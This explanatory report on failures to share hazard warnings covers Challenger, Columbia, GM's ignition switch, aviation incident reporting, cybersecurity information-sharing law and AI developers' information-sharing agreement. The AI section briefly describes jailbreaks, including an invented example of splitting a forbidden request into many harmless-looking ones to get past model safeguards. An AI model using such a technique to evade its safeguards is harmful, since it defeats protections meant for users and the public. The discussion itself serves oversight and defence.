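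On a second call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. A senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer, and the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that they were making no progress. An executive then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

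At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, telephoned Aldrich. They told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the seals were a Level III issue that had been resolved. By 5 a.m. a warning not to launch, given only hours earlier, had reached the director of Marshall as a concern that Thiokol had raised and settled. The director did not tell Aldrich or Moore, because he was not in that reporting channel.

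Information about earlier problems with the seals had been lost in much the same way. After an O-ring failed on a flight in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody entered it in the log that would have brought it to his office. The Rogers Commission also found that as the joint's problems grew, NASA played them down in briefings and reports.

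In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that hierarchy and the division of labour can hide a danger from those in charge without anybody meaning to hide it. She calls this kind of ignorance "structural secrecy". Some filtering is unavoidable. If contractors have 500 open concerns (an invented number) and managers at each of three handovers pass on a fifth of what they receive, 100 reach Level III, 20 reach Level II and 4 reach Level I. Moore could not have dealt with all 500. But if somebody at Level III wrongly marks a concern as settled, the people above cannot correct the mistake, because they don't know there is anything to ask about.

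Vaughan also explains why Level III thought the seals were acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA came to accept the risk because engineers kept fixing the joint and the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

The Rogers Commission was harsher on individuals. It saw "a propensity of management" at Marshall to contain serious problems and solve them internally. Vaughan's explanation seems better for the years of waivers, which went through NASA's own procedures. It is less convincing for the night before the launch, when a colleague had already suggested telling Aldrich and the two managers spoke to him by telephone.

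Challenger's launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the engineers' concerns, but he said this after seven people had died. The engineers could not quantify the danger, and an O-ring had also leaked on a warmer flight, at 75°F. If Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, had heard only that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, now recommended launching, he might have agreed.

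### Columbia, 2003

On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after liftoff. NASA's cameras had no clear view of the impact, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Such a request should have gone through the engineering support room to the Mission Management Team, led by Linda Ham, and then to a flight controller who would contact the military. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces three requests, none of which started on that route.

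The head of the group that reviewed launch film asked a manager at Kennedy Space Center. A contractor's manager telephoned another NASA manager, who called a military office but described his call as information gathering. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, sent its request through the engineering department, where its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, worked. Shuttle managers treated the team's request as something engineers would like rather than something the flight needed.

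On January 22 the military began planning the photographs. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the photographs, and all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The team thought the cancellation was a response to its own request, although Ham had been reacting largely to the calls from other managers. One of its leaders had learned that only a "mandatory need" would change the decision, but most members could not tell investigators what the phrase meant. The team needed photographs to show that the damage might be serious, but had to show this before it could get them. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. According to Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reprints this part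 of the inquiry, he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

The engineers did not use the proper channel, but the managers were also taking informal advice. A tile specialist they trusted told them that any damage would only need maintenance after landing. He was not an expert on the carbon panels at the wing's leading edge, which the foam may have hit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers asked who wanted the pictures instead of whether the pictures were worth having. It also found that no shuttle manager "owned" the team's work. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team", with a defined role and a manager directing it, but nobody gave it that status.

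The team's report was also more reassuring than its evidence. Its engineers used a computer model that NASA had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers reasoned that the model usually overestimated damage, and on January 24 the Mission Management Team heard that the strike posed no threat to the flight. Hardly anyone at that meeting discussed the assumptions. Even with a better channel, managers would have heard the same conclusion unless somebody had also insisted on hearing how uncertain it was.

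Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Before the inquiry had finished, Furniss reported that nobody knew whether photographs would have changed the outcome. The Board's broader explanation of NASA's failures closely resembles Vaughan's, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because she largely wrote the relevant chapter, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out.

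### General Motors' ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition out of the "run" position. The engine and power steering then shut off, and the airbags lost power, so they did not open in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after its engineers had first seen trouble with the switch. The company linked the defect to 13 deaths at the time, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

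GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) described several groups within the company that each had part of the explanation.

| Group at GM | What it knew | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers handling complaints about stalling | The key could slip and stop the engine | That this also disabled the airbags |
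| Investigators of airbag failures | Airbags had not opened in several fatal crashes | That the switch was the cause |
| The engineer responsible for the switch | He had approved a stronger version in 2006 | He kept the old part number, so others did not know of the change |
| Lawyers | Families were suing, and GM might face punitive damages | A technical explanation |

The engineers in the first group classed stalling as an inconvenience to customers, so the repair had to justify its cost like any other improvement. The missing part number later confused the airbag investigators, who could not understand why newer Cobalts did not have the problem. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash, who had all the relevant facts in one file, connected the switch with the airbags.

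GM had people whose job was to make such connections. Two committees considered the switch, and one included engineers from across the vehicle because, Valukas explains, they should have been able to tell whether a fault affected other functions. Neither committee fixed the switch. Valukas wrote that it passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify any actual decision-maker, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which everybody at a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves and does nothing.

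Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed his account. It wrote to him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and accused him of leaving out evidence that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, some of those managers could have acted without knowing about the connection with the airbags, and divided knowledge explains less of the delay.

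### Why groups talk about what everybody already knows

Experiments in psychology suggest that when people who each know part of a problem meet, they often fail to combine what they know, even when nobody has a reason to hold anything back. In an invented example, three managers have to decide whether to repair a factory pump tonight or wait until the weekend.

| | Reasons to wait | Reasons to repair tonight |
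|---|---|---|
| Ana | Orders are due on Friday; night crews cost double | The vibration is getting worse |
| Ben | The same two | The same part broke at another plant |
| Chloe | The same two | The spare pump is out of order |
| All three together | Two reasons | Three reasons |

Three managers may all know the same two reasons to delay a repair, while each knows a different reason to go ahead. If all the reasons carry equal weight, each manager prefers to wait, even though the group has three reasons to repair and two to wait. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the better choice becomes clear only when people pool what each alone knows.

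Chance works against pooling. Suppose that each manager mentions any given fact she knows 40% of the time. A fact that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, which gives it a chance of

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

A fact that only one manager knows has a 40% chance of being mentioned, and the chance that all three such facts are mentioned is 0.4³, or about 6%. The managers also begin the meeting in agreement, so they have little reason to keep talking.

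In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates, one of whom had the most good points. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member read about only some of that candidate's strengths, only 18% did, although each group still had all the information between them.

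Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations, a very large difference for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everybody had all the information. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

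These results are strong, but the experiments are somewhat artificial. The experimenters decide in advance which answer is right, and the participants usually have no boss in the room and nothing to lose. The finding fits GM well, since its committees could have solved the problem with facts the company already had, but it fits the Challenger call poorly, because Boisjoly and Thompson showed everyone their evidence and still lost the argument.

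### Fear and futility

When Reinartz ended the Challenger call by asking whether anybody disagreed, nobody spoke, although Boisjoly still thought the launch was unsafe. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had already had his say and that "there was no point in me doing anything any further". Members of Columbia's Debris Assessment Team told investigators that colleagues and managers might ridicule them if they pressed their concerns. GM's employees were nervous about putting safety problems in writing. Israeli officers had similar reasons for caution after the army reprimanded one of them for a correct warning in 1973.

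In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue that when employees keep quiet about problems, the cause is often the whole organisation rather than timid individuals. Managers dislike bad news about themselves and tend to believe they know best, so they centralise decisions and don't ask for criticism. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. Managers then hear no complaints, so they conclude that all is well.

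That paper offered a theory without new data. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They found that 85% recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and about a quarter said that speaking up would have been futile. An interview study of this size can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are in other workplaces or how many of the unspoken concerns were correct.

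Employees who withhold warnings out of fear need different treatment from those who think reporting is pointless. Anonymity protects frightened employees, but it makes replying to reports harder, and discouraged employees mainly need a reply.

### Have any of the remedies worked?

The first possible remedy is to give every concern a named owner who must either resolve it or hand it to somebody else. The Columbia and GM inquiries both suggest this would help, but they studied failures and did not compare organisations with and without such owners. The nearest experiment is probably *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995). Groups of three students tried to solve a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. They discussed more of those clues when the experimenters told the whole group who knew about which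 suspect. Telling each member privately did not have this effect. An owner may therefore help more if everybody knows who the owner is, though solving a murder mystery is very different from working in a car company.

The case for a duty to answer warnings rests on examples. Four days into Columbia's flight, Rocha sent an e-mail asking whether the crew would inspect the wing, and nobody replied. If Ham had had to send the Debris Assessment Team a written refusal with reasons, she would have learned that the people analysing the strike wanted the pictures. But at half an hour each, answering 500 concerns would take one person about six weeks, which is little for a space programme but a lot for a small firm.

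More data exist on reporting channels that bypass the line manager. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines reports that employees of American companies made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This suggests that frequent use of a hotline is a good sign, but it does not prove that the hotline prevented lawsuits, because companies that encourage complaints may be better managed in other ways.

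A second route for warnings is of little use if the person who receives them defers to those in charge of the first. NASA had a separate safety office in 2003, and a manager there raised the question of photographs with the agency's highest-ranking safety official. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official said he would leave the matter to the shuttle's managers.

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave engineers a source of authority independent of the shuttle programme and had the Mission Management Team practise its role. Outside reviewers judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch, according to BTW Media. That flight, in July 2005, also lost a large piece of foam. The loss shows that the tank still had a fault, but not whether an engineer worried about it would have found it easier to get an answer than before.

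## Why do organisations keep threat information from one another, and what makes them share it?

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit a hillside in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the high ground. The people who knew about the danger and the people who could have removed it worked for competing airlines, and no manager was in charge of both, whereas at NASA and General Motors both groups worked on the same project.

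### A near miss at Dulles

Strong winds had stopped landings at Washington's National Airport, so Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1975) describes a misunderstanding over the words "cleared for the approach". The controller used them when the aircraft was still 44 miles out, expecting the pilots to keep to the minimum altitudes on their chart. The pilots thought he would not have cleared them unless the way was free of obstacles, and began descending to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch, but decided it did not apply to his route. The aircraft struck a hill at about 1,670 feet.

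The crew that had escaped in October flew for United Airlines, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). United had recently begun to let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment, and this crew did so after rereading the chart on the ground. The airline asked several other pilots to interpret the chart, and all of them read it correctly, so it saw no need to recommend changes. It did send its own pilots a notice reminding them that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude.

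United warned its own pilots and also contacted the Dulles control tower, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although people often tell the story as if the airline had warned only its pilots. United's representative believed afterwards that controllers would in future give the clearance about 30 miles out and watch the aircraft on radar when they had time. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. Nobody at the FAA or the airlines had the job of passing such a report to every other airline.

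TWA's crew might not have survived even if they had read United's notice. TWA already had a general awareness that pilots could misinterpret the phrase, because both it and the US Air Force had told the FAA so. The captain also looked at the altitudes on the chart, as the notice advised. He would probably have paid more attention to a specific warning that another crew had nearly hit a hill west of Dulles after descending to 1,800 feet on the same approach.

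### Reports that cannot get the reporter into trouble

Witnesses told the NTSB that people in aviation kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme on April 30, 1975, but soon decided that somebody else should receive the reports. The FAA licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that the agency recognised people would not trust a system it ran. It turned to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on April 15, 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

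Anybody can send in a report, though most come from aviation workers such as pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. An analyst removes whatever could identify the reporter. NASA then puts a selection of the reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. If a report points to a hazard that needs fixing, such as a misleading taxiway sign, NASA alerts the organisation with the authority to act.

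People who file reports get two kinds of protection. The first is confidentiality. In *AC 00-46E*, an earlier edition of its guidance, the FAA promises not to try to find out who sent a report, and cites a regulation that forbids it to use reports in disciplinary cases. The second is a waiver. A pilot who has reported a violation can escape the penalty if the FAA learns of it in some other way. According to NASA ASRS, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. AOPA advises its members that they must also file within 10 days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

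The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report honest mistakes, and AOPA notes that many file for this reason. Their reports still pass the lesson on to other pilots.

NASA also filters the reports it receives heavily. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts from 8,846 reports, or one for every 246, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Recipients seem to have taken the alerts seriously from the beginning. Billings, a NASA scientist, counted 130 alerts in the first three months. The FAA and others replied to 108 of them and were acting on 70.

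These figures show that people use the system, but NASA says the number of crashes it has prevented is unknowable. Monthly reports have more than tripled since March 1996, when 2,568 arrived. The increase probably reflects trust in the system, though the wish for a waiver may explain some of it.

### The sharing game

ASRS gets information from individuals. Companies stay silent for different reasons, and a simple game illustrates the main one. Suppose two firms each know something about an attacker that would help the other. Sharing lowers a firm's own payoff by 2, through lawyers' fees, embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit, and raises the other firm's payoff by 5.

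| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
| A keeps quiet | A gets 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If firm B shares, firm A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by keeping quiet. If B keeps quiet, A loses 2 by sharing and gets 0 by keeping quiet. A is therefore better off keeping quiet whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both keep quiet and get 0, although each would have got 3 if both had shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

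Now suppose that a new law halves the loss from sharing to 1. If B shares, A gets 4 by sharing and 5 by keeping quiet. If B keeps quiet, A loses 1 by sharing and nothing by keeping quiet. Either way, A does better by keeping quiet, though now by 1 instead of 2, and this remains true as long as sharing causes A any loss.

A clearinghouse can change the result by giving information only to firms that contribute. With the cost back at 2, A gets 3 if both firms contribute, and nothing if it holds back while B contributes. A therefore does better by sharing if it expects B to share. If A expects B to hold back, it would lose 2 by contributing, so a new clearinghouse can stay empty even under this rule. The clearinghouse can reduce this risk by holding each firm's information until the other's has arrived.

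Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can enforce the same condition themselves. Suppose that each stops sharing for good once the other holds back, and that after every round there is a probability p of another. A firm that always shares can expect 3/(1 − p) in total, while a firm that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing pays if

3/(1 − p) > 5, that is, if p > 0.4.

With the cost cut to 1, the condition becomes 4/(1 − p) > 5, so p only has to exceed 0.2. A law that lowers the cost of sharing therefore helps firms that expect to keep dealing with each other, though not strangers who meet once. It can also help a firm that gains something from giving a warning. If protecting a supplier is worth 1.5 to a firm, the firm will give a warning that costs 1 but not one that costs 2.

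A rule that makes access conditional on contribution is hard to enforce, because a clearinghouse usually can't tell what a member has withheld. It can count what a member sends, but if it rewards volume, members can send it useless information. The rule would also exclude organisations that have nothing to offer. The small-town water utility in the invented case at the start needed the warning but had no threat intelligence to trade. Conditional access suits an exchange among companies that all detect attacks, but it would do harm if it determined whether a utility could hear about an attack on its own pumps.

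### Do firms that share spend less on security?

In the game above, each firm already has its information. A real firm must first spend money to find threats, and sharing may change how much it spends. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model firms that choose their own security budgets, where part of what one firm learns also protects the other. Each firm spends less than it would alone because it gets some protection free. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the smaller budgets, but a firm can reach its old level of security for less money. Each firm would do better still by receiving information and sending none, so Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that sharing agreements need an added incentive to survive.

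That model leaves out competition for customers, but *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes it. Two firms sell similar products, choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, so firms that share more also invest more. Sharing is worth more when the products are close substitutes, and larger firms gain more from it than smaller ones.

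The second result is surprising because close rivals would seem likely to be the most secretive. It assumes that customers notice better security and buy more as a result. This may be reasonable for banks after a well-publicised theft, but customers can rarely tell which of two pump manufacturers has the safer software. Both papers rely on assumed behaviour rather than records of what firms did, and they reach opposite conclusions about whether sharing raises or lowers investment, so a government can't safely assume either.

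### Clearinghouses for one industry

In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up their own clearinghouses, called ISACs, and American banks formed one the following year. Suppose one bank finds a server that criminals are using to imitate its login page. It sends the server's address to its ISAC, which passes it to every member without naming the bank. The other banks can then block the server before their own customers receive the fake page.

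Members often mark what they send with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels. Information marked red is only for the named recipients, while information marked green can go to the wider community but not to the public. The labels reassure members that they can share something without publishing it. They rely on trust, though, because a recipient who ignores them is more often excluded from the group than taken to court.

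An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) keeps the same firms dealing with each other over a long period, which makes cooperation worthwhile in the sharing game. It can also expel a member. But if every firm that pays its fees can read everything, a firm can still take information without contributing any. Fees pay for the ISAC's analysts, but the analysts also need members to tell them about attacks.

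### The American law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages sharing almost entirely by reducing its drawbacks for organisations. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main protections, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), from another law firm, mentions another for legally privileged information.

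| What a company may fear | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Somebody will sue it for sharing | Protection from liability, if the company followed the Act's rules |
| The authorities will treat an exchange between competitors as collusion | An exemption from antitrust law for threat indicators and defensive measures |
| Journalists or rivals will obtain the information from the government | An exemption from federal and state disclosure laws |
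| A regulator will use the information against it | Limits on regulatory use |
| Its lawyers' advice will lose its confidentiality | Protection of attorney-client privilege |

In return, companies must remove personal information before they share threat information. Privacy was one of the main worries in 2015, but in recent reviews inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

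None of the five protections rewards a company for sharing, and the Act lets a company receive information without sending any. Judging by the game, such a law would do more for companies that already exchange information regularly than for those that have never started.

Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term, which expired on September 30, 2025. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12 that year and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a blog post that takes the dates from official guidance. The law that ended the second lapse extended the Act to September 30, 2026, and applied retroactively. A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry to December 11. Federal News Network reported that industry groups had pressed for an extension after attacks on water systems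 in several states, and that they believed GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, depended on the Act's protections.

A ten-year renewal of the Act has support in both parties. Its main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute has little to do with companies exchanging the addresses of hostile servers. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed two bills that would renew the Act to 2035. He accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

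Supporters have tried to go around the committee. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill on July 22, 2026, that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of artificial intelligence. The Senate's own version had already stalled on July 14, when a 50–46 vote fell short of the 60 needed to open debate. MeriTalk attributes this to military action involving Iran and the size of the defence budget. Business groups asked negotiators in November to keep the House's provision, but *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described a standoff that had lasted more than a year. As of November 23, Congress had not extended the Act beyond December 11.

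### What happened when the protections lapsed

If the Act's protections are essential to sharing, companies should have shared less without them. The Congressional Research Service warned that sharing might decline without the Act's explicit permissions, and that even the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in the absence of a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or expanding what they shared.

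The repeated game predicts this pattern, since companies with established partners have a reason to keep sharing even when the downsides grow, while newcomers do not. But this is only one man's impression, and he leads a group whose members joined to share. A count of what companies sent before, during and after each lapse would be much better evidence.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret. The second lapse lasted only three days, and during both lapses lawyers could reasonably guess that Congress would renew a popular law. Mayer Brown also pointed its clients to an older government statement on how antitrust law applies to such exchanges, so companies had some guidance. Daniel said the federal cybersecurity agency had sent out fewer alerts over the same year because it had less money and fewer staff, so the lapse would be only one possible cause of any drop in the warnings companies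 received in late 2025.

The lapses therefore do not show that the Act is unnecessary, though they do suggest that its supporters exaggerated how quickly sharing would stop. Delay may do more harm to new kinds of sharing. Bureaucracy Times relays a finding by Congress's auditors, published on November 20, 2026, that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers.

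### Does voluntary sharing work?

Supporters of the Act point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. An article in Wiley Connect credits the Act with enabling a stronger response. But the FBI official it quotes was praising telephone companies for inviting the FBI's technical teams into their networks after the break-in. This incident response shows willingness to cooperate more than it shows that earlier warnings got through. The article also recommends lobbying for the Act's renewal, including through law firms.

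The government's own exchange has a weaker record. The Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends indicators from a government server directly to participants' computers, which can start looking for them without waiting for a person to read an e-mail. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This was in large part because one federal agency had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns.

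The fall happened while all of the Act's protections were in force, so legal protection is not enough to keep up the number of indicators shared. But the fall is weaker evidence about companies than it appears. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the programme's indicators come from government agencies, which don't need protection from lawsuits by their customers. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, because one address that stops an attack is worth more than a million that nobody ever encounters.

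*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of digital fingerprints of malicious files. Most feeds had few entries in common, and the larger ones were not reliably better.

Organisations that pay for threat information still get an incomplete picture. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to follow, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one vendor had it about a month after the other on average.

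Little overlap could mean that each vendor sees a different part of a threat, which would be a good reason to combine their feeds. It could also mean that both miss nearly all of it. Suppose that two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for one group of attackers, and that 30 appear on both lists. The first vendor has then found 3% of what the second found. If the two search independently, the first has probably found about 3% of everything there is to find, which makes the total

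1,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33,000.

Combining the lists would nearly double what either customer receives, but would still cover only about 6% of the group's indicators. Actual coverage may be higher, because vendors with customers in different countries or industries would find different indicators even if each did its job well.

Customers of paid threat intelligence seem fairly untroubled by its gaps. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used it and found that they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every threat. The need to save analysts' time also limits what laws to encourage sharing can achieve, since they increase the supply of information but not the number of analysts.

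A later study by Bouwman and colleagues, *Helping Hands* (2022), followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared information about attackers exploiting the pandemic. Nobody had to contribute to read the results. Most of the web addresses on the group's list came from existing industry sources. The group's automatic checks accepted an address only if established security tools already recognised it as harmful, so they rejected many that members submitted, and the volunteers' newest discoveries were among the most likely to be rejected.

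The group still contributed some new information where the threat was new. Existing detection systems had already identified 58% of all the addresses on its list when the group added them, but only 25% of those connected with COVID-19, which made up less than 4% of the list.

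## What do AI developers tell one another?

Each AI developer sees only what people do with its own models. If one company closes the account of a customer who was writing malware, that customer can open one with a rival the same day, and the rival will know nothing about him. Since March 2025, six of the largest developers have had a private arrangement to exchange some of what they see. Two wider schemes, one from the technology industry and one from the US government, were still being planned in 2026.

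### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. In June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The members did not include xAI, Nvidia, the French company Mistral, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

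The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | Splitting a forbidden request into 20 harmless-looking ones gets past the safeguards of several models |
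| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | A group of hackers is sending fake job offers to engineers who can reach a model's files |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | A new model can break into a company's network without human help |

The agreement is deliberately limited to major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. "Threats" here means threats to the models, so none of the categories neatly fits the customer in the invented case at the start, who asked a chatbot about a town's water pumps. If the analyst's company reported him through the Forum, five other AI companies could look for him among their own users, but the water utility would still not hear about him.

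The companies share information through a private channel that the Forum maintains. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Over the year before the announcement, the Forum also worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies would exchange and to set up the necessary legal protections. The Forum's announcements outline the result but do not specify who at each company receives a warning, how soon it must arrive, or whether every member sees everything.

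The agreement is voluntary, so a member that discovers a jailbreak in a rival's model can keep it to itself. The Forum's public descriptions mention no obligation to fix a flaw that another member has reported, or to warn governments or anyone else outside the group.

### What outsiders can check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had "successfully shared the covered information". It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and computer security requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers.

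The update contains no figures, dates or named cases, so an outsider cannot tell how many warnings the six companies exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, or whether anybody fixed a model as a result. Meserole's testimony to Congress four months later added little. He said that the Forum had established the channel and referred readers to the update for details.

The Forum has good reason to keep the contents secret, since attackers could use a public collection of working jailbreaks. That reason doesn't apply to totals, which the Forum doesn't publish either. NASA's aviation reporting system also promises confidentiality, but it publishes how many reports it receives and how many alerts it sends out. The Forum could publish the same figures, along with how long members take to fix what others report, without revealing any jailbreaks.

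The best independent assessment covers the period just before the agreement. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, four of them about sharing, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

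| Question | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Has the company set up or joined a forum for sharing information? | 100% |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 56.3% |
| Does its forum share information about risks? | 43.8% |
| Does it share information with governments? | 12.5% |

All 16 companies passed the first question because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that the consortium's members exchanged information about risks, so they did not automatically give members credit for doing so. Only seven companies earned that credit, mostly through membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements allowing the institute to test their models, passed the question about governments.

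A failing mark means that researchers found no public evidence of sharing. The companies had promised to share information, but not to publish proof of it, so this method would miss confidential warnings between rivals. The scores also involved some judgement. The two people scoring each company independently agreed on 76% of their answers before discussing the rest.

Forum members averaged 74% across all 30 questions, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies earn credit on the question about sharing risks largely by being members, but that question can account for only about 3 of the roughly 33 points between the groups. Wang and colleagues do not show that joining made companies more responsible. The Forum's published guidance may have helped its members, but companies that already took their commitments seriously may also have been more likely to join.

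### Three rivals and a common competitor

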